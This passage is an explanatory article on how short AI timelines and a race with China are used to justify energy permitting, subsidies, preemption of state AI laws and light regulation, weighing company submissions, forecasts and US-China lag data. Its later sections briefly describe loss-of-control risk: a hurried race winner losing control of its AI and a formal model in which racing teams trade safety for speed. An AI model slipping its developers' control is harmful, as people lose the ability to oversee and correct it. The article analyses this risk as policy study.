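# Short AI timelines as an argument for subsidies, energy permitting and light regulation

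## What is claimed and what is asked of government

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and a short timeline puts that date within a few years. AI companies and American officials have cited short timelines in policy arguments. The usual argument is that very powerful AI is close and China is close behind, so government should help supply electricity and capital, override state AI laws and keep federal rules light. Others accept the same timelines but conclude that government should license AI developers.

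Nearly all of the first version appears in a fifteen-page submission that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent to the White House on March 13, 2025, after the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. In the cover letter, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. OpenAI asked for new transmission lines and gas pipelines, faster permits, and tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees for data centers. It wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It also wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted material, and warned that if only Chinese developers could do so, "the race for AI is effectively over." That phrase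 is an example of race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest with China that one side will win.

NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses to the same request that OpenAI answered. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared the prominent ones and found that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined them in pressing for energy and infrastructure.

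### Which AI, and by when

OpenAI did not define AGI or give a date for it. It named only one year for the contest, 2030, which was China's target.

Loosely, AGI means a system able to do most intellectual work at human level. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition about machines usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. A machine that did most paid work but still needed thousands of examples to learn a new skill could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Hassabis's.

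This difference affects the dates people quote. In January 2026 Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance of AGI within the decade. Fortune (2026) compared this with the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world was already beginning to slip past human-level AGI. The two views differ partly over progress and partly over what counts as AGI, and the quoted dates do not separate the two. By October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal, Hassabis had moved closer to Altman and expected AGI within two to three years. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025, a few months after OpenAI used it in the opening paragraph of its letter to the White House.

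Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it more specifically. Its March 2025 submission described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person would, work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory or factory equipment through digital connections. Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." Its web summary of the submission gave a firmer forecast, changing "could" to "will" and ending the window in early 2027.

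A fourth term, transformative AI, describes effects instead of abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for a philanthropic foundation, used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify, for example by speeding up a few important sciences. This term is probably more useful for deciding on power lines and subsidies, since AI's effects on the economy are what would justify them. But the companies mostly give dates for abilities, and inferring economic effects from those abilities requires a separate argument.

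Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI is no longer useful because AI abilities have turned out jagged, far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others. If progress had been even, a system would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, systems may meet them years apart. Toner points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

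OpenAI once needed a contractual test for AGI, because its partnership with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of it. The programmer Simon Willison traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The wording in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit for early investors. In October 2025 they gave an independent panel of experts the final say on whether AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they rewrote the deal so that payments no longer depended on technical progress, which Willison takes as the end of the clause. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attached a comparable test or an independent judge to the forecasts they sent to the White House,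 so it will be hard to establish later whether their dates were right.

### How a data center gets its electricity

The models in question are usually frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. They run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computer servers. About half of a data center's electricity runs the computing equipment and about 40 percent cools it, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide written for Congress.

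High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power plants over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to most customers. Most data centers buy their electricity from the local utility. Some developers contract with a particular power plant, which still feeds the common grid, and others build generators on site, often because that is faster.

Requests for power are stated in gigawatts. A watt measures how fast something produces or uses energy, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), the reactor at Three Mile Island whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy would supply 0.8 gigawatts, and all American power plants together can produce about 1,300. American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption, an average draw of about 22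 gigawatts. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. The whole country added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, according to OpenAI's second submission to the White House, made in October 2025.

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, it must go through interconnection, in which it waits in a queue for the grid operator to study whether it would endanger the system's reliability. Plants built between 2000 and 2007 typically went from request to operation in under two years, but the median for those built in 2023 was five years, according to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration. Utilities also review large users such as data centers. The grid has spare capacity for most hours of the year, so the utility checks whether it could serve the data center on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest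 winter nights. If it couldn't, the data center may have to wait for new lines or plants. A developer willing to cut its demand in those hours might be able to connect sooner.

Permitting covers the government approvals that a power plant, power line or data center needs before construction. The best-known federal step is review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the foreseeable environmental effects of their major actions. For kinds of projects that normally do little harm, an agency can apply a "categorical exclusion" and skip the detailed study. Otherwise it writes either an environmental assessment or a longer environmental impact statement, which as of January 2025 took about four years on average. NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether a transmission line may cross federal land, so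 it may not apply to a data center on private land that buys power from its local utility.

The White House put the average time to build a new transmission line at four years too. OpenAI wrote that lines can take ten years or more, which is consistent with that average if some lines take much longer than others. Companies can generally seek several approvals at once, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum of the separate waits. Still, these lead times (the time between deciding on a measure and its first effect) are long compared with a forecast of AI in two years.

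### Who decides

No single office can say yes to all of this. The main federal body is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose authority stops at interstate transmission and wholesale power. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that regulators have for decades treated even steel mills and refineries as retail customers under state oversight, and data centers inherited that position. The division of powers, as Lawson and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service describe it, looks roughly like this:

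| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where a power plant may stand | Mostly the states; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses reactors |
| Where a transmission line may run | Mostly the states; FERC can step in for some interstate lines under certain conditions |
| How a new power plant joins the grid | Grid operators and utilities, under FERC's rules (most of Texas is outside them) |
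| How a data center joins the grid | Utilities under state regulators, with FERC's role in dispute |
| What customers pay for electricity | State or local utility regulators |
| Whether a data center may stand on a given site | City and county boards, under state law |
| Air and water permits | Often state agencies using delegated federal authority; the Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands |
| Building on federal land | The agency that manages the land |

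A president who wants data centers built quickly controls only part of the process. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed FERC to begin writing rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid. In June 2026 FERC responded by ordering the regional grid operators under its authority to defend their existing rules or propose new ones. According to S&P Global, a Senate bill called the POWER Up Act would settle FERC's authority over large users that connect directly to interstate transmission, but leave siting and construction permits to states and localities.

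States can also restrict data centers. In July 2026 New York's governor paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. In August the governor of Texas halted data center development until officials had audited every project waiting to connect to the state's main grid.

Authority over AI itself is less settled. The National AI Initiative Act, a federal law from January 2021, supports research and led to a voluntary framework for managing risk, but it does not regulate what companies build or release. State legislators have been more active. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures by early March 2025, though most such bills never become law.

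Preemption means federal law displacing state law on the same matter. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, and Congress makes federal law. A federal agency can sometimes preempt states too, but only by using powers Congress has given it. An executive order is weaker still. A president can use one to tell government lawyers to sue a state, or to try to attach conditions to federal grants, but the state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state gives way. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its own request that preemption would take an act of Congress. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made the same objection to President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws. The trade publication Energy Central reported him saying that Congress can preempt states on some issues, "but you can't do it through executive order."

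In the debate over AI law, a moratorium is a fixed-term ban on making or enforcing certain laws. Congress could impose one on the states without replacing their laws with federal rules. New York's governor used the same word for the pause on data centers, which restrains builders rather than lawmakers.

Proposals for federal rules range from light-touch to licensing. Light-touch rules rely on voluntary cooperation and require no approval before a company releases a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, was set up along these lines. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists its tasks, which include testing models and reaching voluntary agreements with their developers. Under licensing, a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval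 before selling a drug. Anthropic took a position between the two in March 2025, writing that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the law should require developers to test for them. A government can also impose de facto licensing, in which it controls releases without passing a licensing law, for example through export controls.

The long-standing worry about licensing is that it would favor the firms already leading the market, because they can afford to meet requirements that newcomers cannot. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that ends up serving the regulated firms instead of the public.

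### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models.
- January 2025: President Biden signs an order opening federal sites to AI data centers; nine days later President Trump signs the order that leads to the AI Action Plan.
- March 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and thousands of others send in their proposals for the plan.
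- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs an order to speed up federal permits for data centers.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release, and the Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July 1, as Lawfare recounted that October.
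- November 3, 2026: Voters side against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted.

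## How the argument is put together

OpenAI's March 2025 letter went from the approach of AGI to a request for gas pipelines, and Lehane left out several of the steps in between. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Transformative AI will arrive within a few years.
2. Whoever has it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. China could be first.
4. A particular obstacle at home, such as slow permits or state AI laws, will hold American firms back during those years.
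5. The government can remove the obstacle in time.

The conclusion is that the government should remove it.

This is a generous reconstruction of the argument, and each premise is necessary. If the leader's advantage would fade within a year, coming second would do little harm. If Chinese firms have no real chance of getting there first, slow permitting would delay some benefits but would not change who gets there first. If faster permitting would not bring the first new power plant online until 2032, and the AI arrives in 2028, the reform may still be worth making, but the AI timeline is a poor reason for it.

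Someone can therefore find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. They aren't independent (the faster AI advances, the more a short lead may matter), and a government might sensibly act on a one-in-three risk of losing something important. But it would also have to consider the downsides of acting, which the five premises leave out. A state AI law that slows a company may also protect people from harm, so Congress's power to override the law isn't enough reason to do it.

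### Two texts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined short timelines with a race against China in Situational Awareness, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from recent progress to call AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were worth about the same again. Multiplied together, these give a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain over four years. He expected more from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. The growth rates are estimates that others can check, but the link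 between more computing power and a given ability is much looser because it rests on a comparison with schoolchildren.

In a later essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that the advantage would last. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would soon follow. Billions of automated scientists could then fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought that with superintelligence, a lead of one to three years, or perhaps even months, could be as decisive. This argument depends on AI improving very fast after it reaches human level. At an ordinary pace, the country in second place might also have AGI before the leader could do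 much with its head start.

He thought China could compete by building power plants faster and by stealing American algorithms. He complained that energy projects in the United States spend a decade in environmental review and permitting before they can be built. Poor security at American labs alarmed him at least as much, because he thought China could steal better algorithms that might soon be worth as much to the West as 10 or even 100 times more computing power. He also wanted a comfortable lead so that American labs could slow down, for example by spending six months on safety at a critical moment. Someone who accepted his whole argument might secure the labs before subsidizing them, and wouldn't necessarily want lighter rules.

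Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. They wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which would oblige manufacturers to fill the project's orders ahead of others. They gave no date for AGI, which they defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

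In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the same report, the commissioners supported the idea of a lasting advantage with the general claim that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power and benefit far into the century. The chapter covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI, and it puts the United States ahead in most of what AI development needs.

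Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, treated China reaching AGI first as a working assumption. He told Axios, in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This rule is sensible for cheap precautions but less convincing as grounds for a Manhattan Project, because no evidence about China could ever count against it.

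The recommendation did not mention permits. Commissioner Jacob Helberg separately suggested that simpler permitting for data centers could help, according to *Congressional Commission Recommends Manhattan Project Initiative for AGI*. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), a member of the commission's staff, describes a Chinese strategy built around "general AI," which aims at goals such as factory productivity and tries to win through wide adoption instead of a single breakthrough. If AI leadership depends on adoption in this way, being first to AGI may matter less than the commissioners supposed.

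### What the companies wrote in 2025

Two months after OpenAI and Anthropic sent in their submissions, Altman gave the Senate Commerce Committee his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race." The three texts cover the premises unevenly:

| Premise | Lehane, for OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Altman, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformative AI within a few years | AGI is approaching; no date | Powerful AI possible by late 2026 or 2027 | AGI during President Trump's time in office |
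| 2. The first to have it gains a lasting advantage | Implied | Implied; export controls would make the lead last | Implied |
| 3. China could be first | Stated: the American lead is narrowing | Implied: China is working on powerful AI | Unstated; the rival is "authoritarian" AI |
| 4. A domestic obstacle will slow American firms | Stated: state laws, copyright, permits | Stated: shortage of power, slow permits | Unstated, apart from a need for more infrastructure |
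| 5. Government can remove it in time | Mostly assumed | Assumed | Unstated |

Lehane offered evidence of rapid progress instead of a date. He said computers had once taken about 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark, or standard test, and now took one or two. He also said the price of a given level of AI ability was falling about tenfold a year.

He also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. This means that each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. Spending on that scale is worthwhile only if the value of each step grows at least as fast as its cost. Lehane wrote that OpenAI believed it does, and Altman repeated this to the Senate. Neither gave evidence for it, although OpenAI's request for public capital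 depends heavily on it.

Lehane warned that the American lead over China was "not wide," but conceded that R1, a widely discussed model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was at best on par with several American ones. He argued that state AI laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. He said little about whether federal help would come in time. His clearest estimate was that quicker security approvals for government purchases might let agencies use new AI services about 12 months earlier.

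Anthropic was more definite about timing. Alongside its "could emerge" forecast, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration." It wanted more electricity by 2027, the same year it thought powerful AI might arrive. Its case for the extra supply depended less on China getting there first than on the fear that a shortage would push American developers to build overseas, in countries that offered cheap energy and whose governments might steal or seize the technology. It relied on export controls against China, which it thought could give the United States a "durable lead." In Anthropic's version, then, the United States needs government protection to keep its lead. Anthropic did not ask the federal government to override state laws.

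Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident" of reaching AGI during the president's term, which ends in January 2029. His co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. Altman called AGI a "weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields." A system could fit that description without changing the economy much, so his confidence about AGI doesn't extend to transformative AI. He made no specific policy request in writing, but in his spoken answers he discussed whether government should approve models before release.

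Much of the urgency depends on the claim that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, but none of the three texts argues for it. Aschenbrenner's earlier work defends the claim in detail, though his version requires superintelligence.

### A race without a date, and a date without a race

By October 2025 OpenAI was asking for more electricity without mentioning when AGI would come. In the company's second submission to the White House, Lehane mentioned AGI only to describe OpenAI's mission. His main argument was now that the United States had an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, more than eight times as much as the United States. He asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. The only deadline he gave for the race was still China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

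The rest of the argument was about economic benefits. According to OpenAI's own analysis, the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. Over five years, OpenAI's building plans alone would need about a fifth of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as electricians. Lehane presented this as an opportunity for workers, and it may be one, but it also suggests that a shortage of electricians could delay construction even if every permit were approved.

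This version is less vulnerable than March's. If AGI turned out to be 15 years away, the country might still want more electricity, and a transmission line that took a decade to build would still be useful. But it loses the claim that a delay of a year or two could decide who wins. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also based its argument on the race. In a passage that Platformer quotes in *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta warned that export controls on freely downloadable models would leave Chinese companies to set the world's standard for AI. That worry is about market share, so it would make sense even if AI stopped improving.

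David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, went further. In August 2025 he wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, since the leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance. A month earlier he had signed the AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that November that China was going to win the AI race, citing cheap Chinese power and regulation by American states. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds" behind. His complaint about power and state laws resembles OpenAI's, but it does not depend on a forecast of AGI.

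The claim that powerful AI is imminent, without the claim of a race, supports quite different measures. Anthropic's submission includes some of these. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask Americans how they use AI, the White House and Congress to study how AI might change the tax base, and federal agencies to build up their ability to test models for dangerous uses. A government that expected powerful AI in two years would have reason to do these things even if China had no AI industry. People who favor licensing can also argue from the claim that powerful AI is imminent.

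Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea of an international safety treaty because he thought any government worried enough about AI to sign one would also see the military advantage in breaking it. This again assumes that a short lead would be decisive. Someone who accepts his timeline but doubts that assumption has more reason to hope for a treaty.

### How near transformative AI is

The period Anthropic named has begun, and AI has advanced quickly enough for its forecast to remain credible. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models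 now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

If that pace held, models would reach a month of full-time work around September 2027 and a year of it around autumn 2028. The trend might not hold, and the measure has limits. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, the longest have answers that a grader can check, and many employers would not give a month's work to someone who fails half the time.

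The leaders of Google DeepMind give similar dates. In November 2026, Shane Legg, one of its founders, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg. Hassabis, who sets a higher bar, said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably three to five years away", according to *The case for AGI by 2030*. That meant 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he estimated two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029. His forecast has therefore been fairly steady since the start of 2025, though a few months before that he had been talking about ten years.

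Mathematics may already be going through something like a transformation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

A common objection to short timelines was that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains. As late as March 2026, Luong wrote that each generation needed more computing power for smaller gains. That may be true of size alone, but Luong also noted that developers had found other ways to improve their models, and METR's figures show no slowdown in the growth of models' abilities.

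The sceptics have a better argument about what happens once a model can do the work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind has excellent models and every reason to use them, so a hospital or a builder will probably need longer to see a speed-up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. If an industrial revolution were a few years away, productivity might be expected to be growing faster by now.

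One reply is that new technologies have often taken time to show up in productivity figures. Another is that the past two years will be a bad guide to the next two if AI plays a growing part in building its successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in late November that this had become a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The first premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about AI's abilities than as a claim about its economic effects. AI that can do most expert work on a computer looks more likely than not by the end of the decade. It is much less certain that AI will change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution by then, and that is the claim that would justify power lines and subsidies.

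### When the speaker stands to gain

Most people who make this argument would benefit if governments accepted it. OpenAI wants public support for an industry it helps lead. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, as The New Atlantis reports in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Lawfare noted at the time that he was raising millions of dollars based on the same thesis.

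A company that gains from a belief in short timelines might announce them whether or not it had good evidence, so the announcement alone is little reason to believe them. The company's interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, since someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 might well start a fund to invest in it.

Some AI companies' policy requests have stayed the same while the reasons given for them changed. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had sought before most people had heard of DeepSeek. Mentions of AGI nearly disappeared between OpenAI's March and October submissions, but the requests for faster permits and relief from state laws remained. This suggests that the requests never depended much on a date for AGI. It doesn't show that they were wrong, since a policy can have several good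 reasons behind it.

Critics have interests too. The Platformer columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic and that he co-hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI. Readers can still easily check his point about DeepSeek against what the companies had asked for earlier.

Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI wanted officials to worry about China, so its concession that R1 was no better than several American models is more persuasive than its warning about a narrowing lead. Google DeepMind likewise had little to gain from reporting that AI had not yet sped up its research.

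Outsiders can't easily test a forecast that draws on a company's unreleased models, which is one reason to value measurements by groups such as METR. Claims about obstacles should be easier to check, because a company that blames permits for its delays can name the projects that are waiting, the approvals they lack and how long each agency has had the application.

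## The race with China as a premise

In OpenAI's March 2025 letter, Lehane cited no source for the claim that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The year matches a national AI plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea in the AI policy publication Transformer.

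### What China planned for 2030

DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) gives the plan's targets in English. China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion in 2017.

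These are goals for an industry, and they mention neither AGI nor the United States. Much of the plan is about using AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts and the armed forces. It comes closest to describing AGI in a passage on research, where the State Council hoped for combined human and machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels."

Lehane still had some basis for the word "overtake." China can't become the world's primary AI center without passing the United States, and the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in which China should build a first-mover advantage. But he mentioned the 2030 goal in the same sentence in which he said American companies were approaching AGI, so a reader could easily conclude that China had set 2030 as its deadline for AGI.

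### What China is pursuing now

China's more recent plans still emphasize wide use of AI. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions AGI in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." But the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so it may suggest something less dramatic than "AGI" does in English.

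Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Luong's account of Chinese strategy similarly emphasizes factory productivity. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for both defense and attack.

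Claims that China has a secret AGI program call for caution, although a government might keep such a program secret. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. A state program to build AGI by the methods American labs use would also need to concentrate an enormous amount of computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to pool China's.

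The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

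The Chinese state mainly wants wide adoption, while some Chinese firms also want AGI. The firms' aims may matter more for the third premise, because OpenAI reached the front of the field without an American national plan for AGI, and a Chinese company could do the same.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The time lag between American and Chinese models has been fairly stable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. DeepSeek had an interest in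 a small number and CAISI perhaps in a large one, so their rough agreement makes both estimates more credible.

The gap looks much smaller in test scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). In May 2023 it had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These figures don't all come from the same tests, so they don't form a single trend.

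A gap of 3 percentage points in test scores and a lag of eight months can both be correct. Suppose the best American model answers 95 percent of the questions on a test and the best Chinese model answers 92 percent. If American models first reached 92 percent eight months ago, the Chinese model is eight months behind. As models approach full marks on a test, the difference in scores has to shrink, even if the lag stays the same.

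The lag also matters more when progress is fast. METR found that the length of tasks models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models eight months behind the leaders can handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

Reports from the second half of 2026 conflict on how far China lags. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the German broadcaster DW described as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key tests. Epoch AI's seven-month average predates that release. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. But by late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A lag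 of between a few months and nine months seems the safest estimate.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they identified, and China about 15 percent. Their count covers only a fraction of the world's machines and ends in March 2025. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the AI Index, although these figures leave out Chinese government money.

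The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022. The restrictions have loosened in places, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best. Chinese companies have adapted by building "good enough" models that need less computing power and by releasing many of them for anyone to download. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

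### Could China be first, and would it last?

If China stays about seven months behind the United States, it will reach AGI about seven months later, whether the United States gets there in 2027 or 2040. China would therefore get there first only if something reversed the order, and a short timeline does not do that by itself.

Chinese labs could overtake American ones through a breakthrough of their own, the theft of an American one, or an obstacle that slows American companies. OpenAI's requests depend on this last possibility. But the obstacle would have to delay American labs by more than about seven months relative to Chinese ones. It would also have to leave Chinese progress intact, which isn't guaranteed, because Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. A narrowing gap is also weaker evidence that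 China will take the lead than it seems, because a company that learns from the leader can get very close without being able to pass it.

China's chances in the race are still well above zero. A seven-month lag is short, China has many capable labs, and it is adding power plants much faster than the United States. The third premise is plausible as a claim about what could happen, but much less convincing as a prediction.

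The second premise, that whoever is first will gain a lasting advantage, doesn't fit the record so far. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese developers have matched every American lead since 2023 within 14 months. Its defenders have to argue that the next lead will be different, usually because AI will speed up AI research and let the leader pull away. CFR suggests that this may already be widening the gap. As evidence against a speed-up, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, though Kavukcuoglu's later comments suggest that this could be changing.

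Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect further doubts in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Some analysts think spies would make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues' main objection applies even if the second premise is true. They argue that a more decisive prize makes the race more dangerous, because a China that expected to lose permanently might attack before the United States could finish, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. They fault Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking such a war. They also point out that a hurried winner might lose control of its own AI.

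### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard mathematical version of the idea that competitors in a race will neglect safety. It models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

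A success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

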